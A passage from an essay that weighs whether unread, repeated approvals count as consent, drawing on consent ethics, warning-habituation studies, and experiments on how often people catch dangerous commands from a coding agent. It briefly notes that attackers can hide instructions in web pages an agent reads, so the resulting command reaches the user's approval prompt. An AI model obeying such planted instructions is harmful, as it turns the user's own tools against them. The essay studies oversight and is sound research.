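The participant, on the other hand, has to understand only three things: that someone is asking for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what it is for. A patient who mishears a request to draw blood as a question about traffic, and says yes, has not consented to the blood draw, but a patient who understands the request can consent without understanding the risks. Gopal Sreenivasan had made a similar proposal in the *Lancet* in 2003, arguing that researchers must take reasonable steps to inform participants,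 but that participants need to grasp only what consenting means and a basic description of what will happen to them.

A developer approving the sixtieth command may not meet even this modest standard. They know that they are being asked for permission and which button refuses it. But if they haven't read the request, they don't know whether the command runs the tests or deletes a folder, so they may not know what they are consenting to.

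In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), the philosopher Tom Dougherty imagines Taylor asking to do something to Cameron as a surprise. Cameron agrees without knowing what it will be. If the surprise turns out to be a punch, Cameron can reasonably object that they didn't agree to that kind of thing. Dougherty tentatively favours the view that Cameron consents to the range of actions they implicitly had in mind. By the same reasoning, an unread approval could still count, but only for the kinds of command the developer expects.

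Dougherty also defends a "Voluntary Ignorance Principle". If the party asking for consent has properly disclosed certain facts, and the other person chooses not to learn them, this ignorance doesn't by itself invalidate the consent. He gives the example of ticking a box saying we have read the terms and conditions when everyone knows we haven't. If the terms are a reasonable length, he says, we take responsibility for not knowing them.

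However, Dougherty thinks nobody can choose to ignore certain facts and still give valid consent. Suppose a refugee is trapped in rubble, and a medic who doesn't speak the same language gestures an offer to pull them out. The refugee gives a thumbs-up, unaware that being moved carries a 50% risk of paralysis or that there are other options. Although the medic has done everything possible to explain, Dougherty thinks the consent is invalid, so the medic has to decide based on the refugee's best interests. He thinks people who consent must know about the alternatives and the rough size of any major risks, though not the details. Millum and Bromwich disagree because they think a person can give valid consent without understanding the risks at all.

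I find no reason in either account to worry about a routine `npm test`, but the accounts differ on a command that could wipe a database.

### Treating the other person fairly

In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, the bioethicists Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer put still more weight on how the parties treat each other. They reject the view that all valid consent must meet Faden and Beauchamp's standard of autonomous authorisation. They argue that consent is valid when people make decisions that fit their own preferences and values, and researchers treat them fairly in the process. On this view, how much people must understand depends on what they stand to lose.

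PRIM&R's *Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*, a discussion of the model by the director of a research-ethics organisation, describes two trials that Miller and Wertheimer compare. One randomly assigns patients with depression to one of two standard treatments with similar risks and benefits. Some patients wrongly believe that a doctor will choose the better treatment for them, even though the researchers have clearly explained otherwise. Miller and Wertheimer think it would be disrespectful to reject these patients' consent, since the patients chose freely and the mistake is unlikely to hurt them. The other trial compares an experimental drug with a placebo. Here the same mistake does invalidate consent, because patients may not realise that they could go without effective treatment.

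Miller and Wertheimer argue that consent rules must also be fair to researchers, who need to know in advance when they can treat consent as valid and should only have to take reasonable steps to check what people have understood. A shop could make a similar complaint about customers who want to cancel because they weren't paying attention.

The director of PRIM&R objected that people should always understand that they are taking part in research, however low the risk, because research aims at general knowledge and not at the best care for each patient. This is a good objection because people can care what they are part of even when it does them no harm. Someone might object to a website selling their browsing history, for example, even if they don't expect to lose anything by it.

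### What it takes to agree without looking

On all these accounts, a person may sometimes leave part of the checking to someone else. Customers rely on courts and competitors, patients rely on their doctors and on ethics committees, and Barnett relies on his friend. Relying on others is normal, and it would be strange if people lost the power to consent whenever they did it.

But people have to know that they are agreeing to something. The Ninth Circuit reached nearly the same rule in interpreting California contract law as the philosophers Millum and Bromwich did in analysing a speech act. On either view, someone who presses Enter just as a permission box appears, thinking they are still typing in another window, has not consented. It is harder to say whether a person who dismisses the box by reflex has.

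The agreement also needs limits that the person could roughly state in advance. Llewellyn bases these limits on what is reasonable, and Dougherty on what the person had in mind. A sealed test environment gives a developer very clear limits. Agreeing to "whatever the agent wants to do on my computer" sets hardly any, and the same is true of a privacy notice that permits use of data for "business purposes".

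The other party also has to behave fairly, and a firm trying to get a quick yes to its cookie banner does not. Even when the maker of a coding agent behaves fairly, an individual command may not be safe. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads, and the developer then sees the resulting command in the same approval box as all the others.

The number of requests matters even on these lenient accounts. Dougherty's principle covers only people who *choose* not to learn what the other party has disclosed, and only when the disclosure is of reasonable length. A developer who decides in advance to trust the agent with a test environment has made that choice, but one who starts the day reading each request and has stopped by mid-afternoon, without ever deciding to, may not have. A year's worth of privacy policies may also be unreasonably long even if each policy is not.

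Millum and Bromwich also warn that researchers risk invalidating consent if they keep communicating in ways they know people can't understand when better ones are available. The same criticism seems to apply to designers whose prompts show `python3 setup.py` without its effects. It is less obvious that a clear prompt becomes unfair because the user has seen fifty-nine others, since the user could still understand it by reading it.

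### Critics of unread agreement

Solove draws on the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin, author of *Boilerplate*. She objects that firms use standard forms to take away rights the state has guaranteed. In her view, clauses that waive the right to sue are coercive and serve only the company. She argues that they also affect people who never signed, because the common law will in practice cease to exist for consumers if enough of their disputes go to secret arbitration that sets no precedents.

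This is a serious problem for blanket assent in particular. In Llewellyn's account, customers can safely skip the small print because judges will strike anything unreasonable in it. But an arbitration clause sends disputes to an arbitrator instead of a judge, so a customer who relies on the courts to police the form may be unable to reach them. In the Uber case, even the question of whether the dispute belonged in arbitration went to the arbitrator. Defenders could answer that judges should police arbitration clauses more strictly, and some judges have, but that answer concedes much of Radin's point.

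In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) argue for abandoning the objective approach to privacy consent. They hold that only a person's actual intention and understanding can justify the change that consent makes. Their proposed standard of "demonstrably informed consent" would require firms to produce reliable evidence that the person understood the consequential terms. They think such checks would be affordable because firms already test employees' comprehension in online ethics training.

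Frischmann and Rajtmajer's proposal takes consent more seriously than any of the others and would also make it much harder to give. A patient who trusts a doctor and would rather not hear the details might fail the comprehension test, and Miller and Wertheimer would call it disrespectful to turn that patient away. A developer asked for approval sixty times a day could not pass a test each time. But if each request took as much effort from the firm as from the user, firms would probably make fewer requests, which Frischmann and Rajtmajer could fairly count as a benefit.

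Solove agrees that most privacy consent is fictional but thinks attempts to make it real are doomed. They can even backfire, because a firm with a record of express opt-in consent may feel entitled to do more with people's data than a firm whose claim to consent is obviously shaky. He doesn't want to ban consent either, because some people do want to trade their data for discounts or free services, and a government that overrode every flawed choice would have to control nearly everything.

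He proposes keeping the practice but weakening its effect. What he calls "murky consent" would give a firm only a limited licence to use data, which regulators could find invalid at any time. The firm would have to obtain consent appropriately, using stronger methods for higher risks, and put people's interests before its own. Consent would not cover uses that people wouldn't reasonably expect, or that create unreasonable risks for them or society. For instance, a firm could not start training AI on customers' data just by adding a line to its privacy notice, unless customers would reasonably expect that use.

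Solove's murky consent looks a lot like Llewellyn's blanket assent, which also presumes agreement and then reviews the terms, but it is stricter on firms. Llewellyn lets a firm rely on its form unless a term is unreasonable, while Solove's firm owes its users loyalty and can never be quite sure whether it can rely on their consent. Solove considers this uncertainty a virtue because it should make firms careful. Miller and Wertheimer's point about fair notice counts against him, though a company that profits from personal data has a weaker claim to reassurance than a medical researcher.

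Another objection is that Solove's duties seem to provide most of the protection. If a firm may use data only in ways that are expected, loyal and reasonably safe, it isn't obvious what the click adds. His best answer is probably that it gives people a chance to say no.

### An act or a state of mind

Much of this disagreement is about what consent is. Barnett and most courts treat it as an act that other people may rely on, while Frischmann and Rajtmajer, like Hurd, hold that its moral force depends on the state of mind of the person giving it.

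An intermediate view, which the law professor Hoffman attributes to Lawrence Solan, treats the objective theory as a rule of evidence. In a famous case, Zehmer signed a contract to sell his farm and later said that he had been drunk and joking. On this view, the judges held him to the deal because they didn't trust a convenient story told afterwards, and the purpose of the rule is still to enforce what people actually agreed to.

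If that is right, a click is only as good as the evidence it provides. It may be decent evidence that someone wanted to use a website, but very poor evidence that they accepted clause 43, since everyone involved knows that hardly anyone reads that far.

Ordinary intuitions seem closer to the courts' view. In experiments by Joanna Demaree-Cotton and Roseanna Sommers, discussed on the legal review site Jotwell, people judged whether characters in stories had validly consented. They cared much more about whether a character was capable of making an autonomous decision than about whether the character had made one. The reviewer suggests that this helps explain why courts bind customers who could have read a contract and didn't, but warns that the experiments were not about unread contracts.

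Whether consent is valid is a separate question from whether anyone is to blame for acting on it. Millum and Bromwich say that a doctor who has no reason to suspect that a patient misheard the question may be permitted to go ahead with the needle, even though the patient never consented to it. The doctor has made an innocent mistake, but a firm that knows its users have stopped reading can't claim that excuse.

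The number of requests matters on both views. If consent is a state of mind, sixty prompts can undermine it even if nobody notices, but if it is an act, the sixtieth click still counts until the party relying on it has good reason to think it no longer means anything.

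## Experiments on repeated warnings and consent banners

Experiments can help show whether repetition is one of the reasons people might approve requests without judging them. Most of the relevant experiments use computer security warnings, and a few use consent dialogs or cookie banners. The experiments date from 2009 to 2025, and none involved AI agents.

A security warning is meant to put people off something dangerous, which makes it slightly different from a consent request, but the two overlap. When a phone warns that an app wants to record from the microphone, a user who taps "Accept" both ignores the warning and gives permission.

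### Attention fades quickly

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed people in an MRI scanner the same security warnings several times. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with each later viewing.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 15 people through a working week. Each day the participants lay in a scanner and looked at 260 images for three seconds each, including 160 warnings, which they rated for severity. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The other half were "polymorphic", meaning that they kept the same wording but changed in appearance between showings, with a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when a person's gaze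 rests on one spot.

Participants averaged 9.1 fixations on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. They saw each warning four times a day, and the average fell by about 0.25 fixations with each repeat, or about 0.75 over the day. They regained 0.37 overnight, roughly half of the day's loss. The brain scans also showed recovery on the second, third and fourth mornings, but not on the fifth.

Changing the warning's appearance slowed the decline. Fixations fell by about 0.31 with each repeat of a fixed warning and by about 0.20 with each repeat of a changing one. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, an earlier report on the five-day study, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) concluded that single-session experiments are a fair guide to what happens over a week. That is reassuring about the older research, although people do not normally see 160 warnings in 15 minutes.

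Repetition seems to weaken the brain's response to warnings about as quickly as its response to other images. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, showed 22 people a mixture of warnings and ordinary screenshots of programs such as Word and Excel, six times each. Some brain regions responded more strongly to the warnings, but the response faded at a similar rate for both. Another 20 screenshots, shown only once, generally drew a stronger response than the last showing of the repeated images, so the participants weren't just getting tired. Activity rose in regions that other researchers have linked to mind-wandering, though this is only weak evidence of what participants were thinking.

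These studies are all small, and they measure attention, not judgment. Drivers barely look at a familiar stop sign, but they still stop. A developer who recognises `npm test` at a glance doesn't need to study it. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that people might look less at a warning and still respond safely, so they ran a second experiment on what people do.

### Three weeks of risky apps

In this experiment, 102 students used a phone app store the researchers had built. On each of 15 weekdays, the students had to choose three apps from a list of ten, install them and rank them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Most were harmless, such as setting an alarm or changing the wallpaper. Four were risky: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling the user's browsing data.

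The researchers told the students not to install any app that asked for one of the four risky permissions, and the students had to pass a quiz on this rule before starting. The researchers pretended to have no connection with the store and said they couldn't vouch for its apps. They also warned that students who reviewed too many dangerous apps might lose their course credit, though the apps were actually safe.

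The students saw 7,248 warnings, or about 4.7 per person each weekday, and roughly a third listed a risky permission. The warning always looked the same for 55 students, while the other 47 saw its appearance change each time among 16 designs, half of them animated. Both groups began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the students with the fixed warning were refusing 55%, compared with 76% for those with the changing warning.

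These figures are catch rates, not approval rates. The students don't seem to have changed their minds about the permissions. In a survey at the end, their average concern was 6.0 out of 7 for the risky permissions and 2.0 for the safe ones. Yet by then, those who saw the fixed warning were accepting nearly half of the risky apps.

The results exclude another 32 students who didn't take part after the first week. If these students found the task most tiresome, the true decline may have been steeper.

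### A slope without a cliff

Vance and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the students' responses to the 2,695 risky warnings. For a typical student with the fixed warning, it gives

log-odds of refusal = 2.082 − 0.027*n*

where *n* is the number of warnings, risky or safe, that the student has seen so far. The odds of refusal are the chance of refusing divided by the chance of accepting, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio.

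At *n* = 0, the odds of refusal are *e* to the power of 2.082, or about eight refusals for every acceptance, which is a refusal rate of 89%. After 50 warnings, the log-odds fall to 0.732, or about two refusals for every acceptance, a rate of 68%. The average student saw 71 warnings over the three weeks. At that point the log-odds are 0.165 and the refusal rate is 54%, close to the 55% the researchers observed.

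For the changing warning, the decline per warning is 0.012 instead of 0.027. The table uses the same starting point for both groups because the small difference in the model's starting values was not statistically significant.

| Warnings seen so far | Refusal rate, fixed warning | Refusal rate, changing warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 89% |
| 25 | 80% | 86% |
| 50 | 68% | 81% |
| 71 | 54% | 77% |

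Each additional fixed warning reduces the odds of refusal by a little under 3%, with no sudden change at the twentieth warning or the fiftieth. This fits Richards and Hartzog's account of a gradual decline. If that account is right, there is no safe daily quota of prompts, because every extra prompt makes people slightly less likely to refuse.

However, the smoothness is partly built into the model, because a straight line in log-odds can't show a sudden drop. If students each stopped reading abruptly but on different days, the average would still have changed gradually. So a refusal rate of 54% could mean that most students were judging about half of the warnings, or that about half of the students were judging nearly all of them. Students did differ a lot. The number of warnings and the model's other predictors explained only about 10% of the variation in refusals, and adding stable differences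 between students raised this to about 35%.

The model also includes a bonus of 0.787 for a risky warning that a student saw after a break of at least a day, which offsets the effect of about 29 warnings. After 50 warnings, it would raise the refusal rate from 68% to 82%. The evidence for this bonus is weaker, because it is statistically significant at the usual level only on a one-sided test, but it fits the overnight recovery in the eye-tracking data. A developer who gets sixty prompts in a single day would not benefit from such a break between them.

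### Why the students refused less

Each student's count of warnings rose over the weeks, so anything else that changed during that time might explain the decline. The students may have forgotten the quiz or grown bored with ranking apps. They may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues call this the "crying wolf" effect, where people ignore a warning because the danger never materialises. It would be a fairly reasonable response to experience, and different from habituation.

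The researchers reply that the students who saw changing warnings also came to no harm, but kept refusing most of the risky apps. This is a good reply because the researchers assigned the two kinds of warning at random. Both groups took the same quiz, did the same chores and met the same harmless outcomes, so the gap of 21 percentage points in refusals at the end probably came from how the warnings looked. Refusals fell by 32 points with the fixed warning, so varying its appearance could have avoided about two-thirds of the decline. The other third could be due to boredom, distrust after false alarms, or habituation that the new designs failed to prevent.

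Both groups started at 87%. If the changing warnings did better simply because red backgrounds and animations are more eye-catching, they should have done better from the beginning.

The experiment also makes it harder to believe that people stop reading warnings only when reading them is no longer useful. The decline can't be due to risky warnings becoming rarer, because around a third of the warnings were risky, and those always stated the risk plainly. The students might have lowered their estimate of the harm, but both groups had equal reason to do that.

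A student who rejected an app had to find another, and once they had tried three, each further app had a 50% chance of being risky too. So some students may have read the warning and installed the app anyway out of weariness, to finish the day's task. A jiggling warning wouldn't obviously fix that. Since the changing designs did help a lot, I think inattention better explains most of the decline.

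### Giving an old answer to a new request

Some older experiments, which Vance and colleagues review, bear on whether people notice when a familiar-looking dialog is asking for something new.

In 2013, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had online workers click through a rapid series of identical dialogs and then changed the message. Only 14% noticed immediately. In 2014, the researchers compared four levels of exposure to a dialog. Showing it more often cut the proportion who immediately noticed a change by about two-thirds. This is some of the best evidence for the volume thesis, because the researchers varied the amount of repetition. The tasks were short and artificial, though, and the workers had little to lose.

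Sunshine and colleagues reported in 2009 that people remembered how they had responded to one browser warning and responded the same way to another, even when the level of risk was different. Ploug and Holm worried most about habits that spread in this way.

Other researchers inferred habituation without measuring it. In a 2011 study by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, for example, people responded poorly to every version of a browser warning, which the researchers attributed to habituation. That may be true, but people could also have ignored all the versions because they didn't understand them.

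Habits may carry over from one kind of dialog to another. Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to accept?* (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People routinely click past licence agreements when they install software, and the more a consent dialog resembled one, the more blindly users accepted it. To tell considered answers from automatic ones, Böhme and Köpsell looked at how long users took to respond and whether they consulted the online help.

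Böhme and Köpsell also found that people were less likely to consent if the dialog asked politely, or if the text on the buttons made it clear that the decision was voluntary. Social psychologists had found the opposite in other settings. Böhme and Köpsell think that politeness had a small positive effect, but that automatic responses to the more coercive dialogs outweighed it. On this evidence, a request that looks routine can get more consent than one written to persuade.

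The sample is very large, and people who use a privacy tool are presumably more careful than most. Böhme and Köpsell found that more people agree when a dialog looks familiar. Years of repetition plausibly explain this, but that is an inference, because the experiment didn't vary how many licence agreements participants had seen before.

### More cookie banners, similar choices

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) provide the strongest experimental evidence against the volume thesis. They recruited Americans to install a browser extension that displayed cookie banners and, where it could, passed users' choices on to the website. The 563 participants in the main sample first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. The extension randomly chose one of six banner designs for each new site.

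During the week, the researchers also varied how often banners appeared. One group saw a banner at most once every ten minutes, and the other at most once an hour. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted, rejected or closed the banners, although the first group should have accepted or closed more of them if frequent requests make people careless. The estimated difference in acceptance was 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 8 points.

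The banner's design mattered far more. With a neutral design, people accepted all cookies 61% of the time in ordinary browsing. When the researchers moved "Accept all" behind one extra click, acceptance fell by 43 percentage points, and most of the people who would have accepted closed the banner instead. Opening the settings took about four extra seconds. Many people who agree to cookies seem not to care enough about them to spend four seconds accepting them, although Farronato and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar layout also confused some participants. Hiding "Reject all" cut rejections by 9 points from a baseline of 14%. Moving "Accept all" to the top of the list raised acceptance by only about 4 points.

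The economist Ginger Zhe Jin (2026), who discussed the study at the US Federal Trade Commission, asked whether people accept because they want what cookies offer or because they fear losing convenience if they refuse. A German experiment also suggests that a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of what people want. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues tested consent notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a shopping website. Fewer than 0.1% of visitors allowed cookies for all purposes when every purpose was switched off by default. Utz and colleagues also say that Europeans have become fatigued with consent notices, but their experiments varied the design of the notices, not their number.

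### What people mean by closing a banner

One result in Farronato and colleagues' study looks like fatigue. With each day of ordinary browsing, participants became about two percentage points more likely to close a banner without choosing anything.

The researchers didn't randomise how many sites each participant visited, so the effect is hard to interpret. When they compared each participant's later choices with the same person's earlier ones, the choices changed with the number of sites visited but not with the number of days. For every ten further sites, closures rose by 2.3 points and acceptance fell by 2.0. The researchers' best guess is that participants were losing interest in the study. The later sites may also have been different, because the extension showed a banner only on the first visit to a site. People would tend to see banners on their regular sites early in the week and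 on less familiar ones later, and they were slightly less willing to accept cookies on sites they hadn't visited before.

Either way, participants agreed less often and increasingly gave no response, whereas the volume argument's fourth premise is that tired people keep saying yes.

Many participants misunderstood what closing the banner would do. 52.2% thought it meant rejecting cookies, 21.7% thought it meant accepting them, and the rest weren't sure. (A later passage on the economic model swaps the first two figures, but the survey results and the introduction both give them as they appear here.) American websites usually collect the data unless the user objects, so about half of the participants expected the opposite of what would usually happen.

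This is a more basic failure than not reading the terms. Even Millum and Bromwich, who require very little of the person consenting, say that people must know how to give or refuse consent. Someone who closes a banner in order to refuse has not consented to tracking under any account that philosophers and courts have offered. European regulators disagree about how to treat these closures. According to Farronato and colleagues, Italy and Sweden regard them as indecision, while France and Luxembourg regard them as refusal.

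For an American website, though, the result is much the same whether a visitor clicks "Accept all" or closes the banner. If repeated requests do lead people to close the banner instead of accepting, the website still has their data, but without evidence that they consented.

### Why the banner result differs

The simplest explanation is that the two groups saw similar numbers of banners. The extension could show a banner only when someone visited a new site, so the ten-minute group saw one on 53% of the sites they visited and the hourly group on 30%. Farronato and colleagues caution that this gap may have been too small to reveal an effect.

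The banner result appears compatible with the decline that Vance and colleagues found in the app store experiment, though the comparison is loose because cookie banners and risky apps are different things. Participants in the banner study visited about 53 sites during the week, so the ten-minute group saw around 28 banners and the hourly group around 16, on top of the 20 or so that everyone had already seen. If care declined at the same rate as it did with the fixed app warning, the two groups' refusal rates would differ by about 3 points on average over the week, and by 6 or 7 points at the end. The banner study can't rule out differences of 6 to 8 points, so it would probably miss an average effect of 3.

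Cookie banners also have no right answer, which is a more fundamental problem. The researchers could count mistakes in the app store because the students knew which permissions to refuse, but nobody could say whether a particular "Accept all" in the banner study was a mistake. Someone might read the first few banners, decide that cookies are fine, and click "Accept all" from then on without looking. They would make the same choice on the fiftieth banner as on the fifth, even though they had stopped judging. So the number of banners could greatly affect people's judgment without changing their choices.

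It is hard to tell from the data how many participants were like this. Some clearly still paid attention to which site they were on. On the assigned sites, participants were about 7 percentage points more likely to accept cookies from a site they normally visited, and 3 points more likely if they had at least heard of it. But differences between people were more than five times as large as differences between websites, so most people had a usual answer and gave it almost everywhere. That could be a settled preference, which would satisfy Dougherty or Barnett, or it could be a reflex.

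The stakes also differed. Nobody in the banner study had been told that a wrong click might delete their photos or cost them course credit. People who start with little concern about a request can't become much less careful. The app store students started out unusually careful because the researchers had just quizzed them on the dangers.

Finally, the participants in the banner study may have been habituated before the frequency test began. They had just answered about 20 banners on the assigned websites and had years of experience with real ones. If attention drops most at the second exposure, as the brain scans suggest, then comparing one person's thirtieth banner with another's fortieth would reveal little. But this explanation is incomplete, because the app store students had surely installed plenty of apps before, and their refusals still declined steadily for three weeks.

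Europeans see more cookie banners than Americans, so they would be a better group for studying long exposure. *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026), a later version of the same paper, adds a survey of people in the United States and the European Union. The two groups had similar attitudes to privacy and preferences about how websites should ask for consent. So years of banners don't seem to have changed what Europeans say they want, but the survey didn't test how carefully they answer a banner.

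A better experiment would randomly give some people many more requests than others, keep the share of harmful requests the same, and count how many of the harmful ones people refuse. An AI agent's commands would suit this experiment better than cookie banners, because researchers can plant a command that plainly ought to be refused.

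## Experiments on people approving an AI agent's commands

Anthropic ran a similar experiment before it made its automated reviewer the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked with the agent in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

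Because the researchers knew which request each tester ought to refuse, they could measure a catch rate and not just an approval rate.

### One dangerous command per session

Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

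| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal from either the tester or the reviewer had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second check would have been most useful. This may be because some commands looked less alarming than others to both people and software.

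Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands the reviewer blocked in these sessions. That number matters for judging the reviewer, because software that blocked every command would score 100%, but it doesn't affect the testers' own catch rate.

### A low start and a further fall

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused about 5%. The reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat.

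The volume thesis predicts this fall, which is steep in relative terms. But a catch rate of 17% near the start of the session means that five out of six testers approved the command before fifty prompts could have worn them down. If all 1,053 testers had refused at that early rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. The decline therefore accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. That share is a little too low if the early group had already begun to tire, but no plausible correction would make fatigue within the session the main cause of the misses.

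In the app store experiment by Vance and colleagues, students began by refusing 87% of risky apps, but the relative decline was similar. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers lowers the log-odds of refusal by about 1.36, and the model from the app store experiment gives 1.35 for fifty repeats of an unchanging warning. The match is rough, since "50 or more" prompts could mean many more than fifty. Still, it suggests that repetition wears people down at a similar rate in both settings, and that most of the difference between the results was there from the start. The students had just passed a quiz on which permissions to refuse, while nobody had told Anthropic's testers to look out for anything.

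The low starting level doesn't entirely rule out the volume of requests as a cause. People who test software for a living have probably dismissed thousands of dialogs, and some of the testers may have used coding agents for months. They could have formed the habit before the experiment began. To find out, researchers would need to compare them with people who had never seen a permission prompt.

The decline is also less certain than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people and don't show that any individual tester got worse. The comparison is fair if the researchers chose the command's position at random, but Anthropic does not say whether they did. If the command instead appeared after a fixed time, testers who clicked through quickly would have answered more prompts by then. The "50 or more" group would therefore contain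 a larger share of careless testers, and the catch rate would fall even if nobody had tired.

Anthropic also does not give the size of each group or any margins of error. If 200 testers saw the command after 50 prompts, a 5% catch rate would mean that ten of them refused it. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%, which is still well below 17%.

### What the testers had to lose

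The testers were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if the test environment had been ruined. Some may have decided at the start that nothing in it needed protecting, in which case their approvals would not be hollow. The experiment can't distinguish these testers from the ones who never looked. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, which would make the catch rate too high.

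Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study on August 7, 2026, and used it to justify changing the default a week later. Its engineers had already blamed constant clicking for "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier article about the same feature. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and small choices of method can't explain a gap of 800 to 6. But Anthropic had little incentive to look for conditions in which people do well. Such conditions may exist, since the company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

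The programmer Simon Willison, commenting the day after the announcement, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but he noted that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of a different claim in the announcement, about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment with the testers.

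### When players expect a third of commands to be threats

People do much better in a browser game in which they approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026), who made the game, analysed more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players caught around 66% of the threats, nearly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

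The conditions in the game were very different. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew their task was to find them. Each mistake lost them points and froze the game for a few seconds. Many players had come from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Any of these factors could have raised the catch rate, while the time pressure probably lowered it.

Some vigilant players also blocked many safe commands. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved every command, even though the point of the game was to avoid doing that.

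Wauters also found a possible sign of fatigue. Players improved over their first few commands, then missed more threats towards the end. He concedes that they may have been rushing to judge a few more commands before time ran out, which seems at least as likely as tiredness after ten decisions.

The game shows that many people can recognise a dangerous command when they are looking for one. So lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers missed. One obvious difference between the players and the testers is how often they had reason to expect danger.

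### Why rare targets are easy to miss

Psychologists have studied this problem in airport security and cancer screening, where nearly every bag or scan is harmless. When targets become rare, people miss a larger share of them, an effect called the low-prevalence effect. In some experiments, making targets rarer raised the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%, even though the targets were the same. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and it has proved hard to reduce.

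*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people searched for a target when it was present about half the time and when it was present in at most 30% of cases, usually 2% to 5%. People may miss more rare targets because they become less able to tell them from everything else, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. The analysis found no reliable change in ability, but the amount of evidence people demanded rose by 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare. Publication bias may have inflated that average, since smaller studies reported larger shifts.

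A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each request gives the reviewer an impression of danger. Impressions of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0, and impressions of harmful ones follow a bell curve centred on *s*, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer refuses whenever the impression exceeds a threshold *t*. The catch rate is then Φ(*s* − *t*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If a share *p* of requests is harmful, and the reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible of either kind, the best threshold is

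*t* = *s*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*s*

As harmful requests become rarer, *t* rises and the catch rate drops.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Catch rate when harm is fairly noticeable (*s* = 2) | Catch rate when harm is obvious (*s* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 34% | 75% | 97% |
| 10% | 46% | 93% |
| 2% | 17% | 85% |

With *s* = 2, the model comes close to both results. It predicts that people catch 75% of threats when threats are as common as in the game, where players caught 66%. When one request in fifty is harmful, it predicts 17%, about what Anthropic's testers caught early on. The match is partly luck, because 2 is an arbitrary value and the testers didn't know how rare the danger was.

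The model also assumes that missing a threat is no worse than refusing a harmless command. That may have been true for a tester with nothing at stake, but not for a developer who could lose a database. If missing a threat were 49 times as bad, the best catch rate when 2% of commands are threats would return to 84%. Real stakes might therefore have helped the testers catch more threats, but perhaps by less than the model implies. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment that set rewards against rarity. People found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards were unequal, but rarity still had the stronger influence.

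The last column is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's result. The commands in its study were plainly dangerous, and a reviewer who takes in the danger should catch 85% of such commands even when only one command in fifty is dangerous. A stricter threshold can't easily lower that rate to the 17% in Anthropic's study. More likely, most testers didn't take in the command at all.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and in 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when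 they are rare. Looking for coloured letters is duller than writing software, and people may misreport their own thoughts. The finding still matters for consent because a reviewer whose mind has wandered approves requests without judging them, while one who just needs more convincing that a request is dangerous still judges each one.

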